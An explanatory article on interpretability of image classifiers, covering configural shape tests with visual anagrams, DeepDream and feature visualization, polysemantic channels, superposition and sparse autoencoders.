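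Training made a large difference for ResNet-50. With the same architecture, a newer recipe with stronger augmentation (random changes to the training photos) and a longer schedule raised the score under fine shuffling from 28% to 62%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since a few of the random changes resemble the test's alterations. Newer training doesn't always help, as EfficientNet and several other convolutional networks still did badly. The CLIP transformer, trained on images and text, came closest to people on every alteration except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

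How much a network relies on colour or texture also depends on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Fields and residential areas have characteristic textures but no standard outline.

Recent transformers also handle outlines well. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes trained to separate objects from their backgrounds using a transformer's activations. The probes still worked for most models when the researchers replaced the textures at random, so shape alone was enough. But a model can separate an object from its background without detecting whether the object's parts are in the right places.

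People kept 97% of their accuracy under coarse shuffling, though they obviously notice when a dog is in nine pieces. They can still name the dog because the parts are enough to identify it. Good accuracy on shuffled photos therefore shows that a person or network doesn't need the arrangement, but it doesn't show whether they use it when the photo is intact. A better test would use pictures in which only the arrangement determines the right answer.

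### Sixteen pieces that make a wolf or an elephant

Doshi and colleagues built such a test from visual anagrams. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged in a 4×4 grid to form either of two animals, such as a wolf or an elephant.

The researchers generated the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. At every step, the program calculated changes that would make the current picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranged the pieces and calculated changes that would make that version look more like an elephant. It then put the second set of changes back in the original order and combined the two sets. After many steps, the picture looked like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the animals had the same black-paint texture on a grey background, so that surface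 detail would not help identify them.

A model gets credit for an anagram only if it names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A model that answers "wolf" whenever it receives these 16 pieces gets half the pictures right but scores zero. There are nine possible animals, so random guessing scores 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs. The numbers of pairs in this table follow from the published percentages.

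| Model | Learned from | Pairs correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Labels | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images alone | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and text | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images and text | 56 | 77.8% |

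In the most striking comparison, SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams as the supervised ViT-B/16, which learned from labels. Both are transformers of the same basic size that cut the image into 16-pixel patches, and their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same, at 75.0% for SigLIP and 76.4% for the ViT. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses arrangement.

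The best models came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second and then chose among nine animal icons. Burgert and colleagues' criticism of icons could also apply here, though these pictures have no competing texture that the icons could draw people away from.

Clues at the seams between pieces don't seem to be enough to solve the anagram. Two pieces might meet to form a shape, such as the tip of a trunk, that exists in only one of the two orders, and a model could use that shape without relating distant parts. BagNets should detect such shapes because their patches straddle the seams, but they scored close to chance, even though the 33-pixel version classifies 61.3% of ImageNet photos correctly.

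With only 72 pairs, a model's score could also depend on a few odd pictures. The researchers generated 1,440 pairs and retested all the models, and the old and new scores correlated at 0.99. The larger set still contains painted animals from one generator, so it can't show how the models would do with furniture or ordinary photos. The painted style probably isn't why the weaker models fail, since they could often name one animal in a pair.

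A network can apparently rely less on texture, such as fur, without relating an animal's head to its legs. Doshi and colleagues tested networks trained on restyled photos, networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the image, and networks that keep only the strongest activations in each layer. All three methods raised the score on the texture-versus-shape test but raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all.

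### From parts to wholes

If a model ends up using arrangement, somewhere along the way its activations have to stop depending mainly on the pieces. To find out where, Doshi and colleagues compared three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each:

- a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces;
- a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces;
- two wolves made of different pieces.

The researchers measured how similar each layer's activations were for pairs of pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures made of the same pieces were the most similar, whatever animal they showed. Just past the middle of the network, two wolves became more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of different pieces. In later layers, the two wolves also became more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. By the end, a wolf and an elephant were no more similar when they shared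 pieces than when they didn't.

ResNet-50 never made this change. Pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar in every layer, and sharing an animal made only a slight difference at the end. Across all the models, those with higher Configural Shape Scores had final activations that depended more on the animal and less on the pieces.

Patches in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so the researchers could interfere with that exchange directly by restricting attention. They used DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which divides an image into a 16×16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they allowed each patch to attend only to itself and to patches within one or two steps. The Configural Shape Score dropped sharply when they restricted a middle layer, and much less when they restricted one near the beginning or end. When they instead blocked attention to the nearby patches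 and allowed it to all the distant ones, the score hardly changed.

They conclude that interactions between patches more than two steps apart are both necessary and sufficient for the high score. However, the two interventions remove very different amounts of input. A patch that can attend only within two steps sees at most 13 of the 256 patches, while a patch that loses only those neighbours still has at least 243 left. Some of the damage in the first case may come simply from removing most of the input.

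The comparison between models doesn't have this problem. The same restriction did less harm to the supervised ViT-B/16, which relies less on arrangement. The researchers also tested four sizes of DINOv2, blocking long-range attention in all the layers before or after a chosen point. Again, the middle layers made most of the contribution that other layers couldn't replace.

### How a transformer keeps track of position

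Relating parts that are far apart also requires information about where each part is. Some vision transformers build the relative positions of two patches (for example, that one is three steps to the left of the other) into the attention calculation, instead of or alongside the usual position codes. Doshi and colleagues tested five supervised ViT-B/16 models of this kind, which scored between 39% and 53%, compared with 24% for the standard version.

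So a transformer can learn to use arrangement fairly well from labels alone. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) state in a conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, that supervised transformers "fail" at the task. That claim is too sweeping given these scores.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026), a follow-up from Harvard, examines what happens to the position codes inside the network. The researchers ran 5,000 ImageNet photos through DINOv2 and a supervised ViT-B/16, and split the activations of each patch into three parts:

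activation = m + p + c

Here m is the layer's average over all photos and positions. The term p is the difference between that average and the average at this position, so it is the same for every photo. The remainder, c, depends on what the photo shows there.

In DINOv2, the values of p form a kind of map, on which patches that are neighbours in the image are also neighbours. The map stays two-dimensional through all 12 layers. In the supervised model, it collapses almost to a line by layer 5 and loses much of the information about which patches are adjacent. The researchers could still recover some positional information from the later layers of both models, but in the middle layers they recovered more from DINOv2.

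The content, c, also changed more from layer to layer in DINOv2 than in the supervised model. The researchers suggest that the supervised model mostly makes its representation of an eye slightly sharper, while DINOv2 increasingly represents it as an eye in a face. This would explain why the middle layers matter so much for anagrams, since the network would need both the map and the content there. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two models, and nobody flattened DINOv2's map to see whether its score fell.

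The two models also differ in what they learned from. DINOv2's training uses two copies of the network, and the copy that receives a small crop of a photo has to match the output of the copy that receives a large one. Doshi and colleagues think this rewards a model for relating parts to the whole, and that matching images to captions has a similar effect. They note that training a model to fill in missing pixels, which also uses images alone, doesn't seem to be enough. But DINOv2 and SigLIP also trained on much larger image collections than ImageNet, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

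### Why dog-head circuits don't settle the question

InceptionV1 has channels that respond to a dog's head only on the correct side of the neck, and others that respond to windows above wheels. A network with such circuits could still be nearly insensitive to arrangement if their outputs have too little weight to determine the classification.

Suppose the pieces of an anagram add 4 to a network's wolf logit and 3 to its elephant logit, whatever order they are in. Suppose also that some of the network's units respond to the order and add a bonus to the logit of whichever animal it depicts.

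| Bonus for arrangement | Picture | Wolf | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wolf | 4.5 | 3.0 | Wolf |
| 0.5 | Elephant | 4.0 | 3.5 | Wolf |
| 2.0 | Wolf | 6.0 | 3.0 | Wolf |
| 2.0 | Elephant | 4.0 | 5.0 | Elephant |

With a bonus of 0.5, the network has working detectors for arrangement, and a researcher who studied its weights would find them. It still misclassifies the anagram, because the bonus is smaller than the lead that the pieces alone give the wolf label. With a bonus of 2, it classifies both pictures correctly.

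ResNet-50 seems to be closer to the first case. It did poorly, solving 12 of the 72 anagrams, but the best BagNet solved only four. The difference suggests that ResNet-50 uses some relationships that span more than 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge also found interactions between distant patches in deeper networks, which points to a weak use of arrangement. Neither Burgert and colleagues nor Doshi and colleagues tested InceptionV1, so its place on this scale is uncertain. The structure of its dog-head circuit would allow a small bonus for correct arrangement, because parts of heads can also reach the later detectors by routes that skip the left-facing and right-facing paths.

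ImageNet gives a network little reason to make the bonus larger. Its training photos don't include dogs with their snouts above their ears, so ignoring the difference rarely causes a mistake. Arrangement matters more for recognizing individual people, because everyone has two eyes above a nose and the exact spacing helps to tell one face from another. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) found that two convolutional networks trained on faces do respond to how the features are arranged, so convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement when the task rewards it. The paper contrasts faces with houses, where the relative positions of the windows are of little use for deciding that something is a house.

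## Why does DeepDream produce animals that do not exist?

DeepDream is a program that alters a photo to increase the activations in one layer of an image classifier. Eyes and snouts appear in clouds and foliage, and parts of different animals often merge. The program's few steps are enough to explain most of these composites.

### A cat with too many eyes

Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer at Google in Zurich, wrote DeepDream in May 2015. His job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results, and he studied neural networks on the side. He recalls in an interview, *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019), that he woke from a nightmare and tried an experiment at two in the morning. He wanted a network to add detail to a photo, as image-sharpening software does. It added details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

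Miller, in *DeepDream*, dates that night to 18 May, though one of the images Bailey published is dated 16 May. By Miller's account, Mordvintsev began with a photo of a cat and a beagle and used only the part with the cat. In the resulting image, the cat had two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches and dog-like features all over its body. A couple of spiders appeared in the background.

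Mordvintsev posted the results on an internal Google site, and that June he and his colleagues described the method publicly. They showed a processed photo of clouds along with four creatures labelled "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". Two weeks later they released the code and announced it in *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015).

### Forty small changes to a photo

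The code came as a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which uses InceptionV1. With its default settings, it works like this:

1. Choose a layer. The default is the output of mixed4c.
2. Make three smaller copies of the photo, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, and start with the smallest.
3. Shift the image sideways and up or down by a random amount, at most 32 pixels each way.
4. Run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
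5. Calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel value would change half the sum of the layer's squared activations.
6. Change each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, so that the average change is 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Then undo the shift.
7. Do steps 3 to 6 ten times. Enlarge the detail added so far, add it to the next larger copy of the photo and carry on there.

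That makes forty changes in all. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and changes the photo.

Step 5 determines what appears in the picture. If the layer's activations are a₁ to aₙ, the quantity to increase is

S = ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

and its gradient for a pixel value x is

∂S/∂x = a₁ × ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ × ∂a₂/∂x + … + aₙ × ∂aₙ/∂x

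The term ∂a₁/∂x is the rate at which the first unit's activation rises as x rises. The formula multiplies this rate by a₁, the unit's current activation. A unit at 3 therefore contributes three times as much to the change as an equally sensitive unit at 1, and a unit at 0 contributes nothing. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, the rates of all active units would be weighted equally.

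The notebook describes its objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This doesn't change the picture, because the two gradients point in the same direction and step 6 rescales them.

Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first change makes it look more like one. The bird units then become more active and have more influence on the next change, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky.

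### Why the parts don't match

Suppose two neighbouring regions of a cloud each activate both a bird unit and a dog unit. Within each region, any increase in one unit's activation lowers the other's by the same amount. The numbers are invented.

| Picture | Left region (bird, dog) | Right region (bird, dog) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cloud | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10 |
| Bird on the left, dog on the right | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 16 |
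| Bird in both regions | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 16 |

The bird-dog scores exactly as high as the complete bird because S has no term for whether neighbouring regions belong to one animal. It is also easier to reach. The right region contributes 5 to the original score, and every small change towards a dog increases that. Turning the region into a bird would first lower its contribution to 4, at the point where both units are at 2. The gradient therefore points towards the dog, and the program draws one there.

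Real units overlap, and some respond to parts in a particular arrangement. Matching parts score higher within the area such a unit covers, which is probably why a single face in these pictures is often more coherent than a body. But the notebook's example is a sky photo 1,024 pixels wide, and a unit in mixed4c can draw on at most 299 pixels of that width. At full size, no unit in that layer can relate a head at one end of the picture to a tail at the other.

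Enlarging the image creates another kind of composite. The smallest copy of the sky photo is about 373 pixels wide. A face that is 150 pixels wide in that copy ends up more than 400 pixels wide in the finished picture. At that size, an eye or a patch of cheek may be large enough to activate face units by itself, so the program draws smaller faces inside the big one.

Dogs are common in DeepDream's pictures because they are common in the training photos. InceptionV1 has many dog channels, and a cat's fur and eyes will activate some of them. Rhizome, a digital art organisation, quotes a team from the 2012 ImageNet contest who found that they could detect a dog's head more reliably than any other part, since dogs' bodies bend into so many shapes. That may partly explain the many faces, although the team was describing its own detector, not InceptionV1.

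What DeepDream produces depends on the images the network was trained on. According to Bailey, it tends to produce architecture and landscapes when the network has learned from photos of places. The artist Mario Klingemann trained a model on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories, and it tended to turn faces into skulls.

The starting photo also affects what appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. The photo's influence fades if someone repeatedly enlarges the finished picture slightly and runs the program on it again. The notebook's example does this a hundred times, and after a while the original sky no longer affects the result. Some patterns still turn up more often than others, so the network's features evidently make certain pictures easier to reach from almost any starting point.

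### Strokes from low layers, animals from high ones

When the notebook uses part of mixed3b, a lower layer, the sky fills instead with edges and textures that resemble brushstrokes in an Impressionist painting. The program runs the network only up to the chosen layer, so units above it don't affect the gradient. Mixed3b has detectors for curves, fur and eyes, but none for a complete dog's head, and a unit there can use only 91 pixels.

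Units in higher layers respond to larger and more specific things. When these units are faintly active, the gradient arranges edges and fur into the heads or wheels that would activate them more, so strokes in the image can become parts of an animal.

### From the dream back to the photo

DeepDream has no stock of animal pictures to copy from, so when it draws feathers and snouts in a cloud, that is good evidence that the layer has units that respond to something like feathers and snouts. Training on labelled photos must have produced those units.

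The DeepDream picture is much weaker evidence about how the network classifies the photo. With the default settings, the calculation stops at mixed4c, so it doesn't use the last four modules or the class weights. The program never computes a label, and it would draw the same picture if every class weight were different. Squaring also treats all activations alike, whereas a logit gives some of them negative weights.

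The size of the activations also matters. Suppose a bird feature has an activation of 0.2 in the original photo and 4 after forty rounds of amplification, and its weight for some class is 0.5. In a simple linear sum, the feature adds 0.1 to that class's logit for the photo and 2 for the finished dream. Amplification can turn a feature that barely affected the photo's classification into the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

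A pig-snail also doesn't show that the network ignores how parts are arranged. Later layers might respond quite differently to a pig with a shell than to a pig, but DeepDream doesn't use those layers. Tests in which arrangement alone determines the right answer, such as visual anagrams, are better evidence of whether the network ignores it.

### A unit, a channel, a layer or a class

DeepDream is one case of a more general method called activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2009. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe it, the method starts from an image x, often random noise, and repeatedly applies

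new x = x + ε × ∂a/∂x

where a is the activation to increase and ε sets the size of each change. The choice of a determines what the picture is about. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the main options.

| Target | What the program increases | What tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One activation at one position | A single pattern in one place |
| Channel | The channel's activations at every position | The same pattern across the picture |
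| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all the layer's activations | Whatever the starting image already resembles |
| Class | The class's logit, or its probability | Things that count as evidence for the label |

Maximizing a class's logit and maximizing its probability can produce different pictures. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing the logit gives better-looking ones. The easiest way to increase a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, without adding much of the intended object. But a picture with a high logit may contain a lot of evidence that other classes share. Nguyen and colleagues note that a picture made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. They prefer the probability for finding what distinguishes a class.

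Pictures made for a single class are also composites. Those made for "ostrich" often had several heads and no bodies. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives two reasons. First, each change to the picture both sharpens the ostriches already there and starts new fragments elsewhere, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. Second, a class covers things that look different, such as red and green peppers, so different regions of a picture can develop towards different versions.

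They tested the second explanation by changing the starting image. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photos of a class into ten groups of similar photos, averaged 15 photos from the middle of each group, and started from those averages instead of from noise. The pictures became more coherent. One showed a red pepper and another a green pepper. For "movie theater", some showed rows of seats and others showed the front of the building at night. The network was the same throughout, so the earlier jumbles must have come partly from the starting image.

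This experiment also produced pictures whose top label was not the one they were made for. Two pictures made for "grocery store" showed produce. The network ranked "grocery store" second for both, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other, because produce is good evidence for a grocery store but better evidence for the fruit itself.

### Why unlimited freedom produces noise

If the method only increases an activation, it rarely produces anything recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture made this way for "bell pepper". A version of AlexNet gives it that label, but a person sees coloured static. If the search starts from a real photo instead, the result can be an adversarial example, such as a photo of a school bus that looks almost unchanged but that the network labels "ostrich".

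One reason is that an image has so many pixels. If changing each of an image's 150,528 values by 1 in the right direction raises an activation by an average of 0.001, changing all of them raises it by about 150, although no one would notice a difference of 1 in 255. Strided convolutions and pooling also leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* suggests that these patterns are an important part of the cause but acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete.

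Researchers therefore limit the pictures the search can produce. The simplest limit is a penalty on fine detail:

score = a(x) − λR(x)

Here R(x) might be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. Blurring the picture a little after each change has a similar effect. Both methods remove noise, but they also weaken real edges.

Another approach is to move, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each change. After a small shift, static that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates a detector, but an eye still activates an eye detector. DeepDream shifts the picture randomly, and repeating the process at several sizes also helps. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* combines shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

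They also had the program adjust the strengths of the wave patterns, from broad to fine, that add up to the picture, instead of adjusting its pixels directly. They rescaled the waves so that fine detail no longer had an advantage, and the pictures improved a great deal. A stricter version keeps the strength of every wave fixed and lets the program change only its position. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses this version to visualize the units that contributed to a prediction.

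The strongest limits come from a second network that has learned what photos look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such network, a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts those numbers rather than the pixels, so every change affects the picture as a whole. The results look far more natural, but it can be hard to tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator. If a classifier responded only to beaks, the search might still produce an entire bird, because the generator has learned that beaks come with birds.

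All of these limits are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation and random transformations to visualize directions found with a sparse autoencoder. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that cause a high activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases from outside the network.

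A coherent picture doesn't always require a learned generator. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) built each picture as a sum of images at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. They adjusted all of these images at once so that CLIP's representation of the picture would more closely match its representation of a description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Adjusting pixels directly produced noise. Adding random shifts and noise, and combining three CLIP models, produced some structure. When they also used many resolutions, the pictures showed whole landscapes with plumes of smoke in plausible places.

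So the same models can produce static or a coherent scene, depending on how the image is searched for. Scattered fragments in a generated picture aren't enough to show that a network has learned only fragments. But the result doesn't apply directly to InceptionV1, because CLIP learned from captions, and models trained that way tend to make more use of how parts are arranged.

### A dog's head that could not exist

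Activation maximization can produce an impossible animal even for a single unit that works well, such as InceptionV1's detector for dogs' heads facing in any direction. Olah and colleagues call the geometry of the resulting picture "not possible" but find the picture very informative.

The circuit behind the unit may explain why. Its left-facing and right-facing channels inhibit each other, and the unit then adds them on different sides of a shared snout. Suppose the evidence on each side of the snout is 3 for one direction and 1 for the other, so that each side contributes 2 after the inhibition. A real dog facing left supplies only one side, so the unit's activation is 2. A picture of a left-facing head and a right-facing head that share a snout supplies both sides, so the activation is 4.

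The optimization raises the unit's activation as high as it can, so with these invented numbers it would produce the double head. Real dogs would still activate the unit, and nothing in the training photos would have taught the network to respond more strongly to one head than to two that share a snout.

The impossible picture can still help show what a channel detects when photos leave this unclear. Olah's talk on circuits gives the example of channel 409 of mixed4b, which is active for photos of dogs' heads. Judging from the photos alone, it might detect only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The generated picture has a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement. The optimization changes the picture only to increase the activation, and it added eyes, so the channel probably isn't just a snout detector.

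A single picture can also make a channel seem more specific than it is. The first picture generated for channel 143 of mixed4a had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several pictures with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photos that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

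## Why does one unit respond to cats and to cars?

Channel 55 of mixed4e, which researchers usually call "unit 55", responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* first presented it in 2017. When the researchers generated deliberately varied pictures for the channel, they got cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues point out that the pictures contain details as specific as a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A channel that loosely detects faces might respond to car fronts, which look a bit like faces with headlights for eyes, but that would not explain the legs. Pushing the pictures to differ from each other can add stray details such as eyes, though it is unlikely to have added whole cars.

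A channel can respond to several things and still have one meaning. Channel 9 of mixed5a responds to various kinds of ball, and InceptionV1's dog-head detector responds to heads facing left or right. Olah and colleagues call any channel that responds to several things "multifaceted", and call it "polysemantic" only if those things are unrelated. Neuroscientists have a similar term, "mixed selectivity", according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

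Whether two features are unrelated is a human judgement, but one useful test is whether later layers must distinguish them to classify the image. Dog heads facing left and right are evidence for the same breeds, so a later unit can use the dog-head channel without information about which way the dog faced. A cat's face and a car's front are evidence for different labels, so a later unit needs other channels to tell them apart. By this test, the cat's face and legs in channel 55 are related to each other, but the car is unrelated to either.

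A mixed channel could also explain the squirrel in the dog. The generated picture might show a squirrel's face because that activates the channel most, while the dog photo might have activated it through something unrelated, such as a collar.

### A car feature spread over dog channels

Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over dog channels. The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, which suggests that the mixing wasn't forced by trouble telling them apart. Olah and colleagues call this kind of mixing superposition, and suggest that it saves channels for more important tasks.

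Later layers can still detect the car, because a combination of channels can distinguish objects even if each channel is ambiguous. Suppose a car activates the channels for snouts and floppy ears but not the one for fur, while a dog activates all three. A later unit with positive weights for snouts and ears and a large negative weight for fur would respond to the car but not the dog. The car feature is then a direction in the layer's activation space rather than a single channel.

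A layer with n channels has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. In superposition, the layer uses these overlapping directions to store more features than it has channels, which causes some interference between the features.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units and has to store three features: cat, car and lighthouse. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

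cat = (0.5, 0.87), car = (0.5, −0.87), lighthouse = (−1, 0)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for whatever is in the image. A later unit reads a feature back by multiplying the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adding the products and applying ReLU. For an image of a cat, the cat readout is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The car readout is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.87 × 0.87, or about −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

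| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Lighthouse readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Lighthouse | −1 | 0 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 → 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds equally to a cat and a car, much like channel 55, and only unit 2 distinguishes them. (For simplicity, these units can be negative, unlike InceptionV1's.)

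When only one thing is present, the readouts are perfect. With a cat and a car together, both readouts fall to half. With all three things present, the directions cancel out and the activations are the same as for an empty image. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no readout of any kind could tell the image with all three from the empty one.

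This is a small price if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each one is in 1% of images, independently of the others. Exactly two of them appear together in about 0.03% of images, and all three in one image in a million. The average squared error, added up over the three features, is about 0.00015. If the layer instead gave the cat and the car a unit each and dropped the lighthouse, the best constant guess for the lighthouse would have an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as large. If each feature is present with probability p, the errors are:

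sharing = 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

dropping one = p(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is one third. If the features are more common than that, dropping one is better. Most ImageNet photos focus on one object, so dogs and cars probably appear together even less often than they would by chance, which makes them good candidates for sharing a unit.

### What small networks learn

I chose the three directions by hand in this example, and training might not find anything like them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with small networks that squeeze many invented features into fewer numbers and then try to recover them:

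h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When the features were usually active, the networks stored only as many features as h had numbers and dropped the less important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With five rare features and two numbers in h, the features' directions formed a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than h had numbers.

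Features that never occurred together were the most likely to interfere with each other, while those that occurred together tended to get directions at right angles. This fits the pairing of cars with dogs. When Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to h, some networks had both units that responded to one feature and units that responded to several, as InceptionV1 does.

Superposition also made the networks more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Such a change can slightly activate many overlapping features, which together can disturb an important one. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far these results apply to real networks, whose features nobody knows in advance.

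Units can also become mixed when there are as many units as features. Two features could have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but the first unit responds to both. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that mixing can start by accident, because random starting weights can assign two features to the same unit even when there are plenty of units, and that training can then strengthen the overlap.

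Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. The car circuit doesn't settle the question, because it shows that the network mixed a feature it had already separated, but not that the network was short of channels.

### Sorting out the mixtures

Mixed channels make circuits much harder to read. If a channel with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Suppose channel 55 has a positive weight to a later channel that responds to tigers and trucks. A researcher can't tell from the weight alone whether cat faces are serving as evidence for tigers, car fronts as evidence for trucks, or both.

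Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating the meanings. They describe a layer's activations at one position, x, as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction and each f, which is never negative, is how strongly that direction is present. To keep most of the f values at zero, training minimizes

loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

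where λ sets how strongly it discourages activity. In the two-unit example, an image of a cat gives the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one direction per unit would need f values of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. With a direction for "cat", it needs a single value of 1. The penalty therefore favours the cat direction, although nobody has told the autoencoder about cats.

Gorton applied this to the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as channels. The autoencoders found curve detectors for the missing orientations, split the double-curve channel and separated several other mixtures. Channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. A channel in conv2d1 that earlier researchers could not classify split into brightness gradients at various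 angles, colour contrasts and other simple patterns.

Gorton checked photos at ten levels of activation, not just the strongest, which makes the labels more trustworthy. But the examples were selected, and Gorton doesn't claim to have shown systematically that the method works this well across the network.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* covers later layers, mixed4a through mixed4e, including channel 55's. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 largest f values at each position instead of using a penalty. In one circuit, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The paper doesn't break down channel 55, which would have been a good test.

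### Newer vision models

The 2025 catalogue of vision-transformer features also used sparse autoencoders, and researchers have since tried them on more specialized tasks. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied one to a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, trained to tell aircraft types apart.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) scored features on how close they came to having a single meaning. Across autoencoder settings, the scores were 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, a general model trained on images alone, and 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, a model trained on medical images. A network with random weights scored 0.038 to 0.202. Both trained models beat the random network at their best settings, but BiomedParse's lowest score was no higher than the random network's lowest. Ten features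 were enough to recover more than 80% of each full model's score on a classification task.

Such scores are hard to compare. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that a common version uses a second model to measure how similar the images for a feature are. Some of these models place all images closer together than others do, so the choice of model can affect the score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out a more basic problem, which is that there has been little complex image data with known concepts to check the features against.

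### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

Many directions can end up "dead", meaning they are almost never active. In one large autoencoder for a language model, 22 million of 34 million directions were dead. Keeping a fixed number of directions active, as in the later work on InceptionV1, is partly a remedy for this.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, because autoencoders that perform equally well can find different ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines this problem. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training, yet scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

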